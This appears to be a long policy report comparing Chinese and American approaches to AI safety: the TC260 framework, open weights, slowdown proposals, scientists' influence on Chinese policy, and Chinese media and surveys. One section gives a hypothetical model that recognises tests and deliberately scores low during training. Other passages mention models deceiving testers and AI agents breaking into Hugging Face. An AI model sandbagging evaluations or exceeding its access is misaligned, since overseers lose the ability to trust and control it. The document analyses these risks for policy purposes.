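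The American side may be even more divided. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and Sam Altman has said that progress "should be slower", but Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Chinese delegates will hear very different rankings of loss of control from an Anthropic researcher and a White House official.

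### Dangerous knowledge as forbidden content

China's internet regulator, which supervises TC260's work on the framework, has long treated harmful AI output as a kind of harmful content. The state academy's benchmark originally listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", in a subcategory that also covered gambling and pornography. Biden's order instead addressed how much more a would-be weapon maker could do with AI than with the internet alone.

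The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. A chatbot that repeats a paragraph about a nerve agent from an old encyclopaedia may fail a content test, although the user could have found the same information in a library. Another chatbot might refuse every question that names a weapon but correct a user's laboratory mistakes when the request looks like ordinary chemistry. It would pass the content test even though it is far more dangerous than the first.

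Siddiqui and colleagues saw signs that the gap was narrowing. The academy later renamed its content category to refer to "bottom lines" or "red lines", and TC260 now writes about capabilities as well as outputs. But the political items remain on the list, and Version 3.0 also covers cognitive warfare, cultural diversity and the "information cocoon", in which users and recommendation algorithms together shut out other views. TC260 now clearly fears both technology escaping human beings and technology escaping the order of state and society, so OhmyNews simplifies a little when it says that Americans fear the first and China fears the second.

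### Falling behind as a safety risk

TC260 makes promoting innovation the "first priority" of its framework and preventing risk the starting point and goal. It also classifies foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they can cut off supplies of chips, software and services. The fundamental principles at the end of the document include a right not to have to choose sides.

American officials treat export controls as trade and security policy that doesn't belong in talks about AI safety. When the Chinese side complained about the controls in Geneva, the Americans thought it was changing the subject. Chinese officials can now point to their country's safety framework, which includes export controls in the same chapter as models that deceive their testers.

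Americans also regard falling behind as a security threat. Amodei has argued that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger the United States, and successive administrations have used export controls to prevent one. Washington addresses this worry in its competition policy, while TC260 has written China's version into a document on AI safety. If either government accepts a limit on development to reduce the risks from AI, it also accepts what it considers another danger, that of falling behind.

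### Open weights

Chinese policy on open weights is more mixed than the table suggests. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that anyone can download. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that the next day Xi told the Shanghai conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but also warned about how fast AI was advancing. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in the open release of K3, or of the latest DeepSeek and GLM models before it.

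Free models win China users and goodwill abroad. They also help China get around bans on advanced computing and bring Chinese technical standards to developing countries, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. The foundation thinks Beijing may introduce tiers of oversight to balance these benefits against the risks. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned in May that safety should not become an excuse for treating open-source models as a security matter.

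TC260 also criticises closed models because their makers design the safeguards alone, under rules that outsiders can hardly check. This criticism is a useful addition to Western discussion of open weights, which often stresses that nobody can recall released copies, although it does not solve that problem.

Chinese companies also differ among themselves over whether to open their models. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites technicians at Moonshot who said that the research team favoured open models while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed ones. ByteDance opens some of its models and keeps others closed. Officials in Washington see strategic value in advanced open models, but Chan's *Why Washington Fears China's Open Source AI* describes a big debate there about Chinese companies' dominance of the field.

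### Slowing down

In September 2026 Amodei called for developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the most advanced work when safeguards cannot keep up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly supported him, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia resisted. Amodei's proposal also included tighter chip controls and action against distillation.

China's Foreign Ministry accused people of spreading threat narratives, and the Global Times called the proposal a Cold War playbook. An opinion article in the Brussels Times sets out the commercial logic. American companies would handicap themselves if only they slowed down, but if China had to slow down too, the United States would keep its lead. China is adding electricity supply much faster than the United States, so it would be accepting a limit just as its own advantages grew.

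Some of the Chinese suspicion is about money. 天极网's *AI造AI！巨头预警的递归自我提升到底是什么？* discusses an earlier appeal by Anthropic for a slowdown or pause, made shortly after the company confidentially filed for a stock market listing at a valuation of 965 billion dollars. In February Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop training if it could not control the risks. The article still explains the danger of self-improvement at length and treats it as a serious risk, including the possibility that a small error in one generation of models grows in the next.

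Chinese researchers were still working on AI self-improvement when TC260 warned about it. On 10 September, four days before version 3.0 came out, Chinese researchers proposed five levels of self-improvement, ending in "the last AI built by humans", according to UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*. They presented self-improvement as a way to cut the rising cost of developing models, but accepted that it still needs human oversight.

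Beijing has not rejected every form of slowdown. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the Foreign Ministry had responded to Amodei's framing but had not taken a position on any particular mechanism. Neither president, however, has endorsed a slowdown. As in the prisoner's dilemma Li Yan described, nobody wants to stop alone. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable* applies this to rival companies as well as countries.

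### Guidance and law

*China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024) calls the first version of TC260's framework "non-binding yet helpful guidance", and Zhao describes the third in the same way. The framework gains force gradually through technical standards. In January 2025, TC260 published a plan for the standards that would carry out version 1.0, according to AI Safety in China, and more detailed rules for particular industries can follow.

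The binding rules are in the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI, which apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. These companies have duties covering training data, annotation, content, user protection and labels, and some must pass a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch. Chinese regulators can also act quickly on harms they consider immediate. For example, they banned AI partners for minors, as AI Safety in China reports in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. A general AI law was not a priority in the 2025 legislative plans, according to AI Safety in China, although experts have drafted several.

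American federal rules on frontier models are mostly voluntary. Companies choose whether to follow the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which relies on a person being able to watch a system and step in. The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* casts doubt on whether this will be possible once AI systems build their successors. Testing before release under the June 2026 order is also voluntary. The European Union's AI Act is binding, and following the EU's code of practice is one way for developers to comply.

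China has binding rules on political content and voluntary ones on models that escape their tests, while the American government has largely left both to companies. Neither government requires its developers to prevent the dangers that the two governments' experts increasingly describe in the same words.

### Who may watch a model in training

TC260 and Amodei both worry about models that behave well only when someone is testing them. Amodei proposes placing an independent evaluator inside the company, with an employee's access to the training process, and setting checkpoints that take effect when a model shows certain dangerous abilities. China's framework calls for developers to confirm during training that a model is safe, but gives outsiders no right to be present.

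The China Academy of Cyberspace Studies helped write version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. Li Yangchun of the academy says in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that the Chinese system combines company self-assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. An official from a technical centre of the internet regulator admits in the same report that routine professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and weak guardrails still needs work.

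Suppose a model begins to recognise tests in its third month of training and does badly on them on purpose. An evaluator inside the company could compare it with the version from the second month and see that its scores had fallen for no good reason. A Chinese regulator who examines the model before its launch, perhaps half a year later, can inspect the training data and algorithms but may see only a finished system with reassuringly low scores for hacking.

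The gap widens if the company never launches the model and uses it only to design the next one, because the Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public and may not apply at all. According to Zhao, they may also not apply to a developer that only publishes a model's weights. Recursive self-improvement, the danger that TC260 named in its preface, would happen mostly inside laboratories, where China's binding rules apply least.

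Amodei's evaluators would be in the right place, but no American law yet gives them a right to enter or stay. OpenAI's proposal of September 2026 would not create one. It includes shared measurements of progress towards self-improvement, rules that trigger an immediate review when human oversight weakens, and common procedures for reporting incidents. Governments would decide for themselves whether to adopt any of these measures, and OpenAI expressly rules out licences, compulsory testing before release and official approval of models.

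Zhao thinks regulatory tradition and the race for AI both explain why the two countries chose differently, but declines to assign a percentage to either. The race affects who can take part. According to InfoCom, OpenAI wants the international network of AI safety institutes to develop its standards. China does not belong to that network. TC260 had warned of the same danger nine days before the article appeared.

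## How scientists brought safety concerns into Chinese policy

In 2021, three years before TC260 published the first version of its framework, a group of Chinese computer scientists wrote a paper on how artificial general intelligence might escape control. They argued that such a system could undergo an "intelligence explosion", improving itself until it far surpassed human abilities, and that without enough countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Sheehan (2024) points out in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that researchers elsewhere had debated the same claims for years. But one of the paper's writers, Gao Wen, was a dean at Peking University, ran a major state laboratory and had lectured the Politburo on AI.

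### Why the Party consults professors

Policy ideas often reach China's government mainly through academics, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). These academics explain the technology, report on what other countries are doing and in many cases advise senior leaders. University presidents are generally Party officials, which keeps research in line with national goals. A professor who wants the leadership to worry about runaway AI therefore has to avoid seeming to argue against economic growth.

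Scientists do much of their advising through committees. Xue Lan of Tsinghua chaired the science ministry expert committee that wrote China's ethical norms for AI in 2021. Such a committee can get a new idea into a ministry document, but it cannot require companies to do anything.

A few scientists have spoken directly to China's top leaders by lecturing at a Politburo study session. The two dozen members listen to an expert, then Xi gives a speech. State media summarise the speech but rarely publish the lecture, so outsiders usually learn Xi's conclusions but not what the expert told him. By June 2025 the Politburo had held only two such sessions on AI. Gao spoke at the first, in 2018, and Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, at the second, in April 2025.

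Regulators also ask for comments on draft rules, but this does not always make the rules more cautious. The Cyberspace Administration published a strict draft of its generative AI rules in April 2023. The final version, in July, put equal emphasis on development and safety. Singer and colleagues link the change to the Party's wish to revive growth after the Covid lockdowns.

### The scientists and their views

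Andrew Yao is probably the most respected computer scientist in China. Born in Shanghai and raised in Taiwan, he spent thirty years at American universities, moved to Tsinghua in 2004 and later took Chinese citizenship. Graduates of his undergraduate programme, the "Yao Class", have founded some of the country's leading AI start-ups. Xi Jinping has praised him in a public letter. Yao had mentioned safety in talks since about 2020, and did so more often and more urgently from 2023. At the World AI Conference in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than people, and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

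Xue, a policy scholar rather than a computer scientist, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He led the drafting of the 2021 norms and of a 2024 paper recommending that governments fund and widely share the results of safety research, such as risk assessment tools, as public goods. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sits on a national committee on AI governance and directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He remains one of the most pessimistic scientists. In a paper he shared with CBS News in September 2026, he wrote that the "hidden danger of human extinction" was growing by the day, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*.

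Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Lab, took up the subject later. In 2024 he proposed a "45-degree law", under which safety should rise as fast as capability, like a diagonal line on a graph. A year later he added a five-level scale with safety standards for each level. The law is hard to apply because there is no unit for measuring safety, but officials liked it. At the 2025 Shanghai conference Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, cited it as a leading example of Chinese thinking about frontier safety.

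Two of the group owe much of their influence to earlier careers. Zhang Ya-Qin is a former president of Baidu and can speak to both companies and scientists. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, led work on a set of AI principles as early as 2019, including one that AI should be *anquan* and controllable. In a February 2025 article, she challenged Yoshua Bengio over open models. She accepted that they may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency helps people find problems.

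Gao's position is harder to classify. At the Shanghai conference in 2024 he called artificial general intelligence a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou wanted an urgent shift of research towards safety. He could consistently believe that such a system would be catastrophic without countermeasures and that it was a long way off. A government that listened to Gao would pay for research and wait, whereas one that listened to Yao would hurry. Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of AI, who wrote the 2021 paper with him, has since predicted that "physical control" will be impossible once machines surpass people in perception and cognition, according to Elmgren and Guest, in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*

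Few prominent Chinese scientists have rejected the danger outright in public. In July 2026, a writer for the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, quoted Yann LeCun for an opposing view. Doubters may be rare, or they may see no reason to give speeches about something they don't expect to happen. Doubt is easier to find among officials. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as powerful but governable through standards, regulation and state oversight.

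### From ethics norms to the Politburo

In September 2021, the science ministry's committee published six norms, one of which included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The norms were not binding. The binding rules issued for companies over the next two years covered recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots, and their drafters at the Cyberspace Administration worried mainly about politically sensitive content.

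Xi adopted the committee's phrase on 18 October 2023, when he announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. By then ChatGPT had been out for almost a year, and Yao, Huang and Zhang Ya-Qin had spoken publicly about the dangers of AI. In June 2024 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state institute that helps write standards, compared AI to a sword of Damocles. It cited Geoffrey Hinton's fear of an AI takeover to explain why China needed a system for evaluating models.

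The Party leadership went further in July 2024 at the Third Plenum, a meeting held about every five years to set economic and social policy. Its decision included a plan to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the Party's own translation. The Chinese word, *anquan*, can mean either safety or security, so Sheehan looked at the context. The plan appeared in a passage on public safety, after disaster relief, food and drugs, and biosecurity, while the decision dealt with AI-generated content in another section. He concluded that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind. Later commentary was less clear. An official explainer listed jobs, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but an official from Jiangsu province called in the *People's Daily* for research on keeping large models safe and controllable.

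The official summary of the Politburo's April 2025 session mentioned "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI and called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Three months later Zheng, who had given the session's lecture, told the Shanghai conference that AI was already showing an ability to improve itself. Once it controlled its own training, he said, it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Concordia AI knew of no earlier public remarks by him on frontier safety. He may have told the Politburo the same thing, but he may also have felt freer to raise the subject once the leadership had endorsed it.

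Legislation has moved more slowly. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a short article on AI that calls for better ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but does not mention loss of control. By early December 2026 China still had no general AI law. Its leaders' speeches had become much blunter. Premier Li Qiang told the "Summer Davos" meeting in Dalian in June that the world could not ignore "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. (CBS News attributes a June warning about loss of control to Xi, probably by mistake for this speech.)

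Xi told the Shanghai conference in July that countries should build laws and systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI always remains under human control (quoted in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, 2026). His sentence combines the Politburo's list of systems with the committee's 2021 phrase about human control. The notes to Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* call the speech's language on safety "strikingly extensive" and describe how China's safety specialists had shifted their focus from bias and deepfakes towards weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

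Security officials also advise the leadership about *anquan*. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that hostile use of AI could endanger political, institutional and ideological security and expose weaknesses in critical systems, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). Chen was mainly describing what China's enemies might do with AI. As the head of an intelligence service, he has more power than any professor, and his warning would justify tighter control of information even if no one studied how models deceive their testers.

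### "Always under human control"

The phrase that Xue's committee used in 2021 has become the standard Chinese formula on the subject.

| Date | Who used it | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Science ministry's expert committee | Ethical norms, after a list of users' rights |
| October 2023 | Xi Jinping | Global AI Governance Initiative |
| July 2025 | Li Qiang, in similar words | World AI Conference |
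| July 2026 | Xi | World AI Conference, as the aim of laws and warning systems |
| September 2026 | Xi | The White House |
| 16 November 2026 | *Qiushi* | Essay on global AI governance |
| 19 November 2026 | Xi | Meeting with Trump in Shenzhen |

The committee wrote China's best-known sentence about AI safety two years before the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Xi adopted it thirteen days before the scientists published their Oxford statement, so the dialogues were not its source.

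The phrase's meaning has changed more than its wording. In the 2021 norms it came after people's rights to refuse an AI service, to leave an interaction with a machine and to stop a system at any time, so a reader could take it as consumer protection. By 2026 Xi was using it to describe the purpose of a national warning system, and *Qiushi* was using it in an essay about threats to human survival. The scientists' warnings could have contributed to that shift, even though the phrase predates them. The phrase does not specify which humans should have control, so a security minister and a computer scientist can both endorse it.

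### How China got a safety institute

The campaign for a Chinese AI safety institute is the clearest case of scientists getting what they asked for. Britain and the United States announced their institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. In June 2024, the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject of a Chinese one at the Beijing Academy of AI's conference, and several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin publicly called for an institute in July 2024 so that China could join the growing international network.

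Months of manoeuvring followed. Beijing and Shanghai each set up a local body, and Elmgren and Guest thought both were seeking national status. Zeng's institute shortened its name to "Beijing-AISI" and hosted its British counterpart in October 2024. Websites purporting to represent a Chinese institute appeared. At the United Nations that September, Zeng showed a slide naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which was close to the final name.

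The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) brought the competing institutions into one network, so the government did not have to choose among them. Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Lab and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The China Center for Information Industry Development is a surprising member, because it mostly serves industry and has done little on AI safety abroad. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or represent development interests among the safety specialists. The association's name also reflects both priorities, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

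Xue's institute at Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the network's launch in Paris in February 2025, and Fu became its public champion. The founding document called for scientific agreement on risks and red lines, and for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version is a little weaker because it calls for early warnings about such systems without mentioning thresholds.

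CnAISDA represents China abroad and advises the government. It does not test models itself, although some of its members do. In June 2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own. Its website was only in English, and it used a telephone number and address at Tsinghua. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and more than a hundred full-time staff.

The network held its first big public event after Paris at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. The three-hour session was the first of the conference's main sessions to be about safety. At the session, Huo confirmed that several institutions had set up the network "with the support of the government", which no official had said in public before. Yu Xiaohui, who heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological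 and nuclear materials. His warning may matter more than the formalities of the event because his academy evaluates models and advises ministries.

In April 2026 MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, still listed Xue, Zeng and Yao among CnAISDA's leaders. There is no public sign that CnAISDA has since gained a budget, a secretariat or the right to examine a model before release. Its members, above all Shanghai AI Lab, continue to do the practical work. This fits Singer and colleagues' expectation in 2025 that the network would matter mostly by raising the standing of the people and institutions in it. Its founders have gained a recognised platform, but Chinese developers do not have to follow their advice.

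### Hinton, Bengio and Russell in China

In July 2025, Hinton had unusually close contact with China's leadership for a Western scientist. Before the Shanghai conference, he joined Yao, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, in meeting Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. During the conference he also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology.

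The official accounts of both meetings are bland. Chen said that Shanghai was "coordinating development with safety", and Long said that China attached great importance to both. Hinton told Long that AI posed several safety risks, had to remain under human control and was a promising area for cooperation. Neither account lists the risks discussed. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised the same risks as in his public speeches, which were mostly about frontier dangers such as loss of control.

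In public, Hinton gave his usual talk, "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?", and stressed that AI might soon surpass people and threaten their survival. Scientists and policymakers from several countries "nodded gravely", according to Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk* (2025), a commentary sent from Beijing. The commentary expressed doubt that the apparent consensus meant much, since experts at one conference after another had identified the same shared risks.

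Bengio gave a keynote speech at the same conference and took part in CnAISDA's session. Stuart Russell joined a panel with Yao and Zhou. Bengio and Russell had both worked with Yao on the scientists' dialogues. Their influence probably works mainly through colleagues like him, who can raise safety with officials throughout the year, while visitors meet officials only briefly.

A year after Hinton's talk, agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. Zhong Yan discussed the break-in in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* (2026), a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website about who should take the blame for runaway AI. Zhong compared the agents to a pupil who climbs out of the examination room to search the teacher's desk for the answers, then explained the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns the planet into paper clips. To show that experts considered the danger real,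 Zhong cited the estimate Hinton gave in Shanghai of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI would escape control completely.

Hinton had evidently reached writers for the Party's website. The article is weaker evidence that he had changed anyone's mind, because Zhong was writing in response to the break-in and used Hinton's figure to support a point he was already making. Zhong also used the incident to criticize Washington, saying its market-led approach paid too little attention to safety. The 2025 visit did not produce a visible change in policy either. Li Qiang's message on safety at that conference was very similar to the one he had given there a year earlier.

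### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, the official Chinese outlet *Qiushi* published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the practical problems of governing AI globally. Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. In an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and could even threaten human survival, Qing warned. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

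The warning is a single sentence at the end of a paragraph on risks that cross borders. It follows faked recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on city water and power systems, and weapons that shorten the time for military decisions. Qing introduces it as "more alarming" than these. Eleven days later, *Qiushi*'s website ran a shorter article made up mostly of the essay's section on challenges, and its editors kept the warning in full.

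Qing's remedies do not match the warning. Qing recommends better tools for detecting risks, red lines, help for developing countries and respect for each country's choice of rules. Because the big powers distrust each other, Qing would begin with less sensitive subjects like climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. A project on flood forecasting might build some trust between Chinese and American engineers, but would teach them little about a model that hides its abilities. Qing also blames "certain countries" for export controls and exclusive clubs, and says the resulting mistrust has delayed joint risk assessment.

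The essay does not call for slowing down, and jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy. Some Chinese readers also understand 智能爆发, the term for "intelligence explosion", as a looser "burst" of intelligence. But the sentence about goals at odds with human expectations makes little sense if the term only described a booming industry. A Party journal would not publish a warning about human survival by accident, so we can at least conclude that Chinese officials and scholars may now discuss the idea without seeming eccentric.

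### Did the dialogues change Chinese policy?

Zhang Ya-Qin has made the most direct claim that scientists brought safety concerns into Chinese policy. In September 2024 he said that many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements as a "critical and credible source of references" for policies and regulations. He was in a position to know, but he was also a founder of the series, speaking in the organisers' own announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, and he named no Chinese document.

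The overlap of people is better evidence. Yao, Xue and Fu all signed IDAIS statements, and Yao and Xue also helped build CnAISDA. The wording overlaps too. The IDAIS scientists set out red lines in Beijing in March 2024 and proposed early-warning thresholds in Venice that September, and CnAISDA's founding document included both five months later. With so many of the same people involved, it is unlikely that the two groups arrived at these terms separately. However, the document shows what the scientists wanted, and the government has not made it policy.

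Closer to the leadership, similarities between the scientists' proposals and official policy are weaker evidence of influence. Seven months after the Venice group asked for incident reporting, tripwires and contingency plans, the Politburo called for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. But two months before Venice, the Third Plenum had already called for "monitoring, early warning, and risk prevention and control" in biosafety. Chinese officials have a standard vocabulary for disasters, and they may simply have applied it to AI.

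Several other causes would have pushed China in the same direction. Gao and Huang made the argument about self-improvement and an intelligence explosion in a 2021 paper, and Qing's warning resembles theirs at least as closely as any IDAIS statement. Western ideas had influenced their paper, but through publications that anyone could read. ChatGPT then made the subject urgent for Chinese scientists some months before the Oxford meeting. In 2026 the Hugging Face break-in gave officials a real American case to worry about.

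Foreign contact also began before IDAIS. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue started in October 2019, according to CISS, Fu's centre. It dealt mostly with military AI, but through it Fu, a former vice minister, was hearing American experts explain how AI systems fail, four years before the IDAIS meeting in Oxford.

China's leaders also wanted a place in the bodies that write the rules for AI. Sheehan notes that Chinese officials had often worried about being excluded, which may be why China signed the Bletchley Declaration. Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews, think the same ambition was probably the main reason the government backed CnAISDA. On this account, the scientists needed that ambition because it let Yao and Zhang argue that without an institute China would be absent from meetings where others were setting the standards. A minister could accept that argument without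 believing that AI might cause human extinction.

The case for foreign influence is strongest for CnAISDA, because the foreign model came first and Chinese scientists publicly asked for a counterpart, which they got within about eight months. But the model came from the British and American governments at Bletchley, and the IDAIS meetings seem to have helped mainly by giving Chinese supporters of a counterpart shared proposals and regular contact with foreign colleagues. For the leaders' speeches, one can say only that the dialogues probably gave Yao, Xue and Zhang more confidence and better arguments for a case that some Chinese scientists were already making. A memo or early draft that cited an IDAIS statement would be stronger evidence, but none is public.

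The scientists' most demanding proposals have had little visible effect. No published Chinese rule requires developers to register large training runs, submit safety cases or stop when a model crosses a red line. Asking developers to slow down has also become harder. In February 2026 the China Daily commentary *Superintelligence development* argued that it was "better to slow down a bit" than to risk an irreversible disaster, and said the countries with the most advanced AI bore the greater responsibility. In September, according to CNA, an editorial in the same newspaper dismissed American developers' appeals for a slower pace as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance.

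## Safety awareness in Chinese media and companies

China Daily publishes in English, largely for foreigners, so its editorials are a poor guide to what most Chinese readers learn about the dangers of AI. Chinese technology media cover the subject in more depth, often by summarising Western essays. In January 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the risks of powerful AI. The next day AI Era, a technology account with millions of followers on the messaging app WeChat, posted an earnest summary and called Amodei "gentle and elegant". Amodei prominently supports American chip controls against China, and the essay describes the Chinese Communist Party as a threat.

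### Four Western essays in Chinese

For *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, collected 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four essays predicting superintelligent AI within a few years. The sources include WeChat accounts, technology and finance sites, and threads on Zhihu, a question-and-answer website.

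| Essay | Main idea | Chinese articles | Estimated readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner | The US should keep its lead through an AI Manhattan Project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | States may deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "AI 2027", Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | The US and China race to superintelligence | Over 20 | Over 1 million |
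| "The Adolescence of Technology", Dario Amodei | The main risks of powerful AI and how to defend against them | Over 20 | Over 1 million |

The readership figures are rough. Most sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more. The article does not explain how the fellow searched for sources or turned views into readers, so someone who opened three summaries may have been counted as three readers. Some of the interest also had little to do with safety. Aschenbrenner's essay was covered again about a year after it came out because of his hedge fund's returns.

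The fellow classed 85 per cent of the sources as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay's argument. Some readers took the warnings seriously. One Zhihu user compared humanity to people in the back of a car discussing where to eat while the front is already over a cliff.

Chinese editors removed much of the politics. Competition between the US and China is central to all four essays, but only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned it, usually in passing. The share was 60 per cent for "AI 2027" and 18 per cent, probably about four articles, for Amodei's essay. "AI 2027" describes a race between the two countries, so China is hard to cut from it, though AI Era did so by printing a shortened timeline. Amodei's criticism of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) was easier to remove. Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a Chinese financial news provider, translated nearly the whole essay but left out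 the paragraph that singled out the Party. A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities".

The fellow thinks editors probably made these cuts on their own initiative, since the original essays are freely accessible in China and some outlets discussed the passages about the country. Few state-affiliated outlets covered the essays. The Paper, a state media outlet, covered two, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third. AI Frontiers concluded in May that China had no coherent official line on transformative AI, which left room for Western ideas. Those ideas may have had less room since September, when the Foreign Ministry and state media attacked Amodei's call for a slower pace.

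The study shows that Chinese readers could easily find these arguments, but not whether they believed them. It also cannot show how much of China's AI coverage deals with danger, because the fellow looked only for articles about four essays on that subject. The evidence on policy is even weaker. Sheehan's research describes how Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers bring foreign debates into rulemaking, and the fellow infers that writers at AI Era and similar outlets may influence officials and developers, but the article does not trace any rule or company decision to this coverage.

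The fellow's more modest advice to organisers of dialogues seems sound. Organisers can assume that technically literate Chinese participants already know the basic arguments Western writers make about superintelligence, but not that they have read those writers' views on the Chinese government.

### Optimism in the surveys

In April 2024, Corvino and Li questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, China's two leading universities (*Survey*, 2024). Eighty per cent agreed or strongly agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society. Corvino and Li contrast this with an Ipsos poll in which only 35 per cent of Americans thought AI offered more benefits than harms. They translated many of their questions from Western surveys to allow such comparisons, but elite students are a very different group from a national sample of adults.

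The gap extends beyond students. According to Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45 per cent in the United States.

Chinese and American views on extinction look more alike. The Chinese students ranked misaligned AI last among the possible causes, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. AI also came last in an American poll with a similar list, where an estimated 4 per cent of adults thought it the most likely cause and 42 per cent chose nuclear war. In the same poll, 48 per cent of Americans expected more good than harm from AI, well above the Ipsos figure, so small differences between countries on that question mean little.

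Although the students were optimistic about AI, Corvino and Li found that 85 per cent wanted the government to regulate it and only 6 per cent did not. In other countries, optimists tend to want less regulation. About 61 per cent of the students thought AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. The students worried most about surveillance, followed by misinformation and existential risk.

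Optimism may also mean something different in China. Asterisk suggests that among people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, optimism and fear can look the same to an outsider. A clerk who is learning to use AI because she expects to lose her job if she doesn't may well tell a pollster that the technology is beneficial.

The New York Times' *Where are China's AI doomers?* (2026) describes official concern about more immediate problems. The government was preparing a plan for AI's effect on employment. It had also ordered companies to block politically sensitive content and to keep users from becoming dependent on AI companions. Xi had told Party leaders that AI must not "spiral out of control".

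Comparable polling of Chinese AI researchers is hard to find, but their publications offer indirect evidence. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier safety over the previous six months, and found that eleven research groups had written a substantial portion of them. This shows that the work had spread beyond a few famous professors, but it doesn't show how worried the average engineer at Alibaba or DeepSeek was.

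### What the companies promised

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit the following February. Each framework was to set out what level of risk the company would consider intolerable, how it would test for that risk, and what it would do if it could not keep a model below that level. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese signatory at the summit. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the drafters had approached Chinese companies shortly before the summit, and does not attribute the low number of Chinese signatories to a lack of interest.

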